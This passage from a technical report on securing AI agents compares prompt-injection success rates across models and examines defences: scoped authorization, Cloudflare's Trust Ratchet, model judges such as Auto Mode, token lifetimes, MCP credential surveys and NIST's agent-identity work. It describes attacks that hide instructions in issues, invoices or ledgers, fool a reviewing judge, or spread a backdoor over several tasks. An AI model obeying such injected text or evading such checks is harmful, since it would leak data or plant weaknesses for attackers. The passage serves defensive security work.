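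The competition is a good test of attack B because the organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's current job, such as adding a backdoor to code while fixing a bug. Narrow scope would not stop such actions. The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who posts to a public tracker knows less, but can often practise on the same model beforehand.

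Developers also publish results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In a comparison by VentureBeat, only Anthropic's card, for Claude Opus 4.8, showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

The table combines the competition with several later or separate tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a baseline from late 2025. The website Superalign repeats Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 against Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Opus 5. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's first open model, whose weights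 anyone can download. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and says it funds with its own money.

| Model and setting | Attack | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, coding tasks | People who adapted their attacks | Each attempt counted separately | 2.51% | Dziemian and colleagues |
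| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | Shade | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | Superalign |
| The same, with added safeguards | Shade | 200 | 57.1% | Superalign |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding with restricted tools | Shade | 200 | 0% | Superalign |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
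| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Beam | One fixed message, in two sets of tasks | 1 | 3.1% and 3.6% | Reflection AI |
| Beam, with a warning in its instructions | The same message | 1 | 0.3% and 0% | Reflection AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
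| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so only rows from the same test can be compared directly. Within the same test, Opus 5 was less than half as likely as Opus 4.8 to be compromised in 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

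Low attack success rates are easier to achieve against prepared attacks than against an attacker who adapts. The newer Gray Swan benchmark uses a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the Beam results, a few lines telling the model to treat tool output as data cut the success of one fixed message to almost nothing, but Reflection AI warns that this does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. When Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario, few attempts worked, but it still succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Harder tasks may expose further weaknesses. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider during long office tasks.

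### How often attack B remains available

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would rise to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%. The widening gap suggests that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others. The competition results support this, since about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. An attacker who fails repeatedly against one company may therefore do better to try another.

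An attacker can try another prompt injection with little effort. In the competition, one template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be the same one repeated. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so their 8,648 successes represent far fewer distinct methods. The repetition also shows how well a single method can work across different targets.

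The 15-attempt figures give a rough estimate for the coding agent. Suppose 1,000 companies run such agents on public issue trackers, in situations like the benchmark's, and an attacker posts the same 15 prepared issues to each. At least one issue would succeed at about 20 companies if all the agents used Opus 5, about 200 if they used GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 940 if they used Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Nemotron estimate is based on Gray Swan's tracker.

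These numbers measure how often the attack would work if tried, and nobody has good data on how often attackers try it. The success rate would be lower at a company whose limits already block the harmful action, and higher at one facing an attacker who tailors each issue. Any single malicious issue will probably fail against a company using one of the best models, but the same odds are attractive to an attacker with a thousand targets.

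Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough. They call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it.

### Authorizing the payment instead of the payment tool

Anthropic's guide describes several ways to decide what an agent may do, from fixed roles to permissions that depend on the time of day or a risk score. Hardt objects that all of them grant an agent access to a tool. The details of each call go through input validation, which only rejects malformed or suspicious values. He argues that a company should authorize the details themselves, for example by allowing an agent to move "at most $3,000, to this payee, once, before Friday".

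Suppose an agent pays invoices, and hidden text in one of them supplies an attacker's bank account number. The number has the right format, so it passes validation, but a permission limited to a named payee would block the payment. The login company Auth0 describes a case without such limits, in which a support agent that should issue small goodwill refunds receives the scope `billing:write` because no narrower one exists, and can then refund a $10,000 order.

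Agentic Mesh applies the idea to code. A grant might let an agent run one repository's tests for the next five minutes, or change files in two named folders. A separate program checks the grant and the arguments before carrying out the action. The example company could allow one pull request to `shop` that changes only the folder containing the bug. Then the attacker's issue could not make the agent change the login code or the release script.

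These limits fail if an attacker can choose their values. For example, the model might read an attacker's invoice and request permission to pay the attacker. If the issuer grants whatever the model requests, the limit is useless. The payee has to come from a source the attacker cannot influence, such as a list of approved suppliers or the user's original instruction. When the details aren't known until the agent has prepared the action, UT Austin's slides recommend that a person approve a hash of the exact action, so that nothing can change between approval and execution.

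The service or the issuer must also record each use to enforce "once", as it must for South's limit on the number of operations.

Companies can do this without Hardt's own protocol. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry details such as an amount and a payee, but services have to understand and enforce them. Hardt mentions the extension as one of the standards missing from Anthropic's guide. Even a well-chosen limit allows any action within it, so an attacker could still get the agent to pay an approved supplier $3,000 for a $300 invoice.

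### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, which Silverlock set out in August 2026, makes permission depend on what the agent has already done. A request allowed at the start of a task may be forbidden ten seconds later because the agent has since read something sensitive.

Someone first writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system grants the agent only the permissions that the template, the person behind the task and the agent's own service all allow, subject to the data owner's rules. Nothing can expand these permissions while the task runs, but a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can reduce them. The company lists in advance the events that trigger a reduction, such as reading a confidential report, and the permissions that each event removes. Removed permissions do not return until somebody authorizes a new task.

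Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles accounts for a finance team every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor.

1. **The task starts.** The system sets a ten-minute ceiling that covers the report, the two ledgers, the support operation and one summary in a fixed format. The harness holds the key that the agent's token requires.
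2. **Protected data arrives.** The harness fetches the report but does not yet show it to the model. The ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. The harness stops any outdated work, the network closes the affected connections, and every enforcement point confirms the change. Only then does the model receive the report. If a confirmation is missing, the harness keeps the report back.
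3. **The attack arrives.** A note in one of the ledgers tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The model follows the instruction, and the harness refuses the call. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses as well.
4. **The agent reports its result.** A trusted program checks that the result contains only a status and numerical totals, stores it, and returns an identifier. The agent can use the identifier to post that stored result to the finance channel, and has no other way to send anything.

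At step 3, the token is current, the key is correct and the agent is the one it claims to be. The support operation was part of the task's original scope, so an ordinary narrow token would have allowed the history to leak. The ratchet blocks the leak because the route closed before the model saw any protected data. For that route, the defence doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the attack, so it meets Anthropic's test.

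The coding agent is a harder case. If reading a private repository removed the right to write to a public one, the agent could not copy private code into `shop`, but it also could not finish a fix that needs a private library. Under Silverlock, that work would continue as a new task that starts with the same restrictions, unless an authorized step first clears the material for release. For code, that step would probably be a human review.

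The ratchet is also meant mainly to prevent data leaks. An agent can hide a weakness in `shop` without reading anything confidential, so a rule about confidential reads would not be triggered. Silverlock presents a design without test results, and it is unknown how much legitimate work the design would block.

### Gaps in fixed limits

An output that the company permits can still leak confidential data. Silverlock acknowledges that information could leak through a compromised destination, an output format that allows too much, or a connection that bypasses the checks. The finance summary contains only numbers, but if the trusted program checks only their format, an attacker could replace a 12-digit total with a customer's account number of the same length. The attacker would also need access to the finance channel, and the program could remove this risk by calculating the totals itself. The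 coding agent has no comparable fix, because its output is code and free text that strangers are meant to read.

Actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combinations "aggregation bounds" and list them among the field's main unsolved problems. A permission to pay $3,000 once per task lets an agent that runs every night pay out $90,000 in a month. The ratchet handles one important combination, in which an agent reads protected data and then sends it out. But it works only within a single task, and an attacker could spread a backdoor over five small fixes in five tasks. To catch this, the company would need a record that spans tasks and a rule for recognising the harmful pattern.

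An agent that serves a whole team can also cause harm through valid access, without any attacker. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. The agent reads the figures for Alice and later uses them to answer Bob's question. Its permissions allowed both actions. Silverlock identifies no widely used system that prevents this from end to end, and suggests either separating each person's work or limiting the agent to what everyone in the group may see.

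The third difficulty is that somebody has to set the limits in advance. This is easy for a job that reads the same two ledgers every night. It is much harder for a bug fix, because part of the work is finding out which files matter. Limits that are too narrow stop the agent before it finishes, but loosening them gives an attacker more access.

Silverlock proposes using the logs to improve templates. The system suggests removing a permission if successful tasks never use it, and may suggest adding one if tasks keep failing because of the same refusal. A person decides whether to make each change, which applies only to later tasks. Silverlock warns against relying on these patterns alone, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

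### A model that judges each request

Another approach is to have a reasoning system decide, at each request, whether the action makes sense. According to Silverlock, Google's Beyond Zero, published in May 2026, puts such a system behind every access decision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called Auto Mode, which replaces the prompts asking a user to approve commands with an automatic safety check.

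A model that reviews an agent's actions can handle cases that fixed limits miss, because a rule can refuse only what its author foresaw. Given a bug report and the proposed fix, the model can check whether the change is related to the bug. It might flag a $3,000 payment for a $300 invoice, and it doesn't need a template for an unusual task. It can also let harmless actions through without asking a person, who may stop reading the prompts if there are too many.

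There is some evidence that Auto Mode helps stop attacks. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, wrote that a well-trained model, detectors for injected text and Auto Mode together reduce the success rate of attacks to "~0". *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Auto Mode in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

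The two results are compatible. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true failure rate of up to about 4% could still produce no failures. The scenarios were also not drawn from the attacks an expert would devise after studying the system. Rehberger ran too few trials to estimate a rate precisely, but an attacker needs only one reliable method.

Silverlock objects that an attacker can influence the judge through the same text that influences the agent. A developer could reduce that influence by showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, but the judge would then have less information about why the agent proposed the action. By Anthropic's test, a fixed limit makes an attack impossible for the actions it covers, while a judge only makes the attack more tedious.

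Silverlock treats the two approaches as complementary, because fixed limits leave the judge with fewer and less dangerous decisions. In the example company, fixed limits would keep the agent away from private repositories, the release process and unknown addresses. A judge would review the fix itself, because no fixed rule can tell good code from bad. If the attacker fooled the judge, `shop` could gain a hidden weakness, but the agent still couldn't reach the private repositories.

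## The cost of running these controls, and how far they are in use

A developer only has to paste in a static API key once, and the agent keeps working even when the company's login servers are down. Short-lived tokens, hardware-bound keys and human approvals are all less convenient, which partly explains why so many agents still use static keys.

### Load on the issuer

If a large company runs 30,000 agents and each renews its token every five minutes, the issuer has to produce 100 tokens a second (30,000 ÷ 300 seconds). Renewing every minute would raise that to 500.

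The real load is likely to be higher. A harness that waits until the last second to renew risks losing access, and one that renews halfway through each token's life doubles the number of requests. An agent that needs separate tokens for the code host and the cloud service doubles it again. With early renewal and two tokens per agent, five-minute tokens for 30,000 agents require 400 requests a second. The requests can also arrive in bursts. If a scheduler starts every agent at midnight, all 30,000 request a token at once and again at each renewal, unless each harness adds a random delay.

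Ordinary servers can sign hundreds of tokens a second in software. The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested took 350 milliseconds per signature, so an issuer that kept its signing key in TPMs like it would need 35 of them to sign 100 tokens a second. An issuer that signs at that rate and wants hardware protection for its key needs a hardware security module built for higher volumes.

Companies also can't always choose lifetimes as short as the five-minute default that Artis proposes. Amazon documents a minimum of 15 minutes for the temporary credentials of an assumed role, and Microsoft documents a minimum of 10 minutes for Entra access tokens with a configurable lifetime. Google limits service account access tokens to an hour by default and lets callers request shorter lifetimes. A company whose agent needs Amazon could still issue its own five-minute tokens for a proxy that calls Amazon for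 the agent.

### Outages, clocks and lapsed certificates

When an issuer goes down, agents with valid tokens can keep working at any service that checks the tokens itself. They stop when their tokens expire, so an agent can work through an outage only if it is shorter than the time left on its token.

If every harness renews its token halfway through the token's lifetime, five-minute tokens have between 2.5 and 5 minutes left when the outage begins, and all 30,000 agents lose access within five minutes. One-hour tokens would have between 30 and 60 minutes left, so a 47-minute outage would stop about 57% of the agents. The longer lifetime makes the company more resilient to outages but also gives a thief more time to use a stolen token.

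Google's central identity system failed for 47 minutes on 14 December 2020. According to the company's incident report, the system could not issue credentials or look up user accounts, and virtually all requests that needed a login failed. An automated quota system had wrongly recorded the identity system's usage as zero and cut its capacity. Longer-lived tokens would not have helped much, because Google's services needed the same identity system to verify each request. An agent can keep working during an issuer outage only if the service it calls can check its token without the issuer, and these self-contained tokens are also the hardest to revoke.

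Retries can overload the token issuer as it recovers and cause a second outage. If all 30,000 agents have lost access and each retries once a second, the issuer receives 300 times its normal load of 100 requests a second. Even without retries, an issuer that can produce 200 tokens a second needs two and a half minutes to give each agent one. Harnesses should therefore wait longer after each failed attempt and randomize the delay.

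The outage may also leave work half finished. The coding agent could push a fix and then lose its cloud token before it runs the tests. If the harness restarts the task, the agent may open a second pull request for the same bug, so the harness needs a record of which steps succeeded. Some companies will be tempted to keep a static key for emergencies. An attacker who finds that key can bypass the issuer, so the key should be kept offline, and any use of it should raise an alarm.

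Clock errors matter more as token lifetimes get shorter. If the code host's clock runs two minutes fast, a five-minute token works for only three minutes, and a one-minute token has already expired when it arrives. Services often allow some leeway for this, but a minute of leeway also doubles the time a thief can use a stolen one-minute token.

An expired certificate can stop agents even while the issuer is running. If a harness fails to renew its certificate, its open connections may survive, but it can't open new ones. If the issuer's own certificate expires, services reject every agent certificate that depends on it. On 3 February 2020, Microsoft similarly let an authentication certificate expire, and users could not get into its Teams chat service for hours.

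### Delay on each call

Checking a DPoP proof takes little computing. One signature check with the usual algorithms takes well under a millisecond in software on a current server. If each check takes 0.1 milliseconds, a service handling 1,000 requests a second would use a tenth of one processor core for them. It is harder to share the list of used proof IDs between servers and to handle the extra round trip when the service requires a nonce.

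A token exchange adds a round trip to the issuer, but only once for each new service or sub-agent. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that starts 20 sub-agents one after another spends a total of one second on exchanges. The signed delegation evidence that Liu and Yu tested added about 42 milliseconds per task.

Signing in a TPM can be much slower, because the agent may need a signature for every call. The figures below are for an agent that makes 2,000 calls in a row. The first and last signing times are assumptions, and Sambrook and Sovio measured the other two.

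| Where the key signs | Time per signature | Added to 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 0.1 ms (assumed) | 0.2 seconds |
| Software emulation of a TPM | About 10 ms | 20 seconds |
| A physical TPM | About 350 ms | 11 minutes 40 seconds |
| A cloud hardware module, over the network | 10 ms (assumed) | 20 seconds |

Sharing a TPM makes the delay worse. If 40 copies of the coding agent ran on one machine and its TPM handled one signature at a time, each copy could make only one call every 14 seconds. Other TPMs may be faster, so a company should measure its own before requiring a hardware signature on every request.

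The company can avoid most of the delay by using the TPM less often. With a certificate-bound token, the harness signs once per connection. Alternatively, the TPM can sign only when the agent renews its token, and the issuer ties each new token to a temporary key in software. Renewing every five minutes takes about four seconds of TPM time an hour. With this option, however, malicious code can copy the temporary key and the token and use both elsewhere until the token expires.

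### Approval fatigue

Several of the designs ask a person to approve risky actions. A developer running ten agents that each asked for approval six times an hour would receive one request a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. Reading each for 20 seconds would take a third of the day, so the developer would probably start approving requests without reading them.

NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with an attack on human logins, in which the attacker sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. A habit of clicking "allow" also weakens the audit trail, because a recorded approval no longer shows that anyone considered the action. NIST raises a second problem with frequent prompts. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask its user for more information, and someone could abuse it to ask for a password. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation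 for sensitive information.

Ganesan's design asks for approval only of high-risk actions, but Ganesan concedes that user studies are needed to show whether people would read the prompts carefully. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a series of actions at the start. Such a plan could replace many prompts with one, but it protects the user only if software outside the model refuses any step not in the plan.

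### Lost devices and failed updates

Nobody can back up a key that cannot leave its chip. This hardly matters in the cloud if each task gets a new key, but someone who loses a laptop also loses every agent key on it.

With Ganesan's separate key for each service, a developer who lost the laptop holding an agent's keys to ten services would have to register a new key at all ten and cancel the old ones. The developer approves the new registrations with a passkey, and Ganesan recommends one that, like the agent's keys, cannot leave its device. If the passkey was also on the lost laptop, the developer cannot approve the new keys. A second passkey on another device solves this, but it has to be set up before the loss.

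A developer who loses their only passkey has to convince a helpdesk of their identity. An attacker may be able to impersonate the developer and get a new key registered without access to the original hardware. The recovery process therefore needs checks about as strong as the login it replaces.

Attestation adds another way to lock out legitimate machines. A firmware update changes the measurements that a TPM records, so the machine fails its next check unless the verifier already has the new reference values. A company that updates every machine before adding those values could lock out all of its agents at once. It can avoid this by adding the new values first, testing the update on a few machines, and removing the old values after updating the rest.

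### Formats, root keys and privacy

Ganesan lists six forms of attestation that an agent's machine might produce: those of TPMs, Apple's App Attest, Android, and confidential-computing systems from AMD, Intel and Amazon. With his assurance levels, each service doesn't have to check all six forms itself, but somebody still has to maintain a verifier that can. A mistake in that verifier could give a software key the same assurance level as a hardware key at every service that relies on it.

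All of these statements depend on a root key that belongs to a hardware or cloud company. Anyone who stole it could forge evidence that a key was in secure hardware when it was in a file. The company that runs the agent cannot prevent this and may not notice it.

A theft of a different kind of signing key shows how serious that could be. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens and read US government email, taking more than 60,000 messages from one agency. Short lifetimes don't protect against a forger, who can write any name and expiry time into a token and make another when it expires. The guidelines from NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, make cloud providers responsible for protecting such keys. Customers have to configure the service properly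 and review permissions, and both sides have to cooperate when they revoke access or investigate an incident.

Attestation can also expose the person behind an agent. If a developer's agent proves to a code host, a bookshop and a medical website that its keys are in the same chip, the three could compare records and link the agent's activity. Using a separate login key for each service does not prevent this if the attestation identifies the chip. In December, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) raised the wider question of what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

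Ganesan would send services only the assurance level, which he calls a partial solution. A stronger one is Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is, but he leaves this to future work. It would also make it harder for services to recognise and block a particular compromised machine.

### Surveys of Model Context Protocol servers

The best-known adoption figures come from Astrix, a security company that sells short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for agents. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers 5,205 open-source repositories related to MCP. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

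These figures are rough. A language model read each project's README instead of its code, and it couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%. About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real servers, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 4,000. Skverer also favoured popular projects. Still, among servers whose credentials the model could classify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, so moderate errors would not make OAuth the more common of the two.

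Two later studies tested live servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 servers through internet search engines designed for security researchers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) audited 414 servers in July 2026.

| Study | Sample | Static keys or tokens | OAuth | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
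| Skverer, October 2025 | 5,205 open-source repositories | About 53% | About 8.5% | 26.4% unclear; about 12% needed no credentials |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 29.0% | 30.45% | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers | Not given separately | 8.2% | 91.8% lacked OAuth |

The 8.5% and 30.45% figures measure different things, so the rise does not show that OAuth use more than tripled in seven months. Skverer looked mainly at the credentials a server needs to reach another service, while Zhou and colleagues looked at how callers log in to the server itself. One server can use OAuth for its callers and a static key for the database behind it. Padilla's much lower figure may reflect his sample, because an audit that calls a server's tools is easier to run on servers that don't require a login.

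Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations with little to protect, but one let anyone query over 5,000 customer records. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, including some that could let an attacker take over an account.

None of these percentages measures the use of key-bound tokens or hardware-bound keys. MCP's OAuth rules still rely on bearer tokens, so the share of agents with these stronger protections could be far below the share using OAuth.

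### Leaked secrets

GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). The number of public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Leaks of keys for AI services grew by 81%, to about 1.28 million.

MCP configuration files contained 24,008 distinct secrets, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. That is a small part of the total, but the protocol was only a year old at the end of 2025. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

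In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had found to be valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked, so relying on people to replace leaked keys had failed in most cases. Tokens that expired within an hour would have been useless long before then, unless the leak also included a way to renew them.

### Why static keys persist

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many MCP tools ask for API keys because the service behind them does not support OAuth. The agent's owner cannot fix this alone. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows which services are involved. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets in MCP configuration files, and PostgreSQL connection strings, which can contain a username and password, made up 14%. Three web-search and scraping services accounted for another 34%.

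Static keys are also quicker to set up, even where better options exist. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. GitGuardian found that popular MCP setup guides often tell developers to put keys directly in configuration files or commands. A developer who follows such a guide has a working agent in minutes, and nothing later forces them to replace the key. NIST concludes that consumers will go on sharing their credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

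### Brokers for old keys

A company can protect a static key with a broker, a server that holds the key and uses it for the agent.

1. The company gives the key to the broker and deletes every other copy. If the key was ever in a file that others could read, the company replaces it first.
2. The agent logs in to the broker with a short-lived, key-bound token and asks for an action.
3. The broker checks whether this agent may take the action.
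4. The broker adds the static key and sends the request to the service. It removes any credentials from the reply before it passes the reply on.

The agent then has no static key to reveal in attack A. The broker can also impose limits that the service lacks. For instance, it can allow only reads even if the database password also permits deletion. It can log agents separately when they share a key, and that key has to be changed in only one place.

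The service will still accept the key from anyone, so the protection fails if a forgotten copy remains in a file. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it may hold hundreds of keys. Agents cannot reach the old services while the broker is down. The broker does not stop attack B when the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do.

Some tools marketed for this purpose do much less. Astrix's free MCP Secret Wrapper fetches a key from a vault and puts it in the MCP server's environment variables at startup. This removes the key from configuration files, which would prevent many of the leaks GitGuardian counts. Skverer claims that it leaves no exposed secrets on the machine, but malicious code with the same user's privileges may be able to read the server's environment variables while it is running. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper does not narrow a key's permissions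 or shorten its lifetime. For services that accept only static keys, a broker that makes the call itself is safer, because the key never reaches the agent's machine.

### NIST's agent identity project

NIST wants to help companies replace these keys by showing how existing identity standards can work for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published Booth and colleagues' concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they follow, and how to limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026).

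Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, counts over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). He put the number of emailed responses at around 650, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and the larger group preferred to adapt them. He also said NIST usually starts such a project when the standards are much more mature.

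The work since then has produced guidance but no demonstration. In August, NIST published a blog post on bad habits it had seen, such as people sharing their own credentials with agents, and later released a summary of the comments. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the center outlined a demonstration for software development, which is also the coding agent's setting. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens, which apply to agents as well as other software but are not part of the agent project.

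*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out the ten principles that will guide the demonstrations. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and that the company can revoke. People should step in when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

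In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST had not yet published a draft project description. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST will eventually publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products. Companies that deploy agents before then have the principles and the token guidelines, but no tested NIST design to copy.
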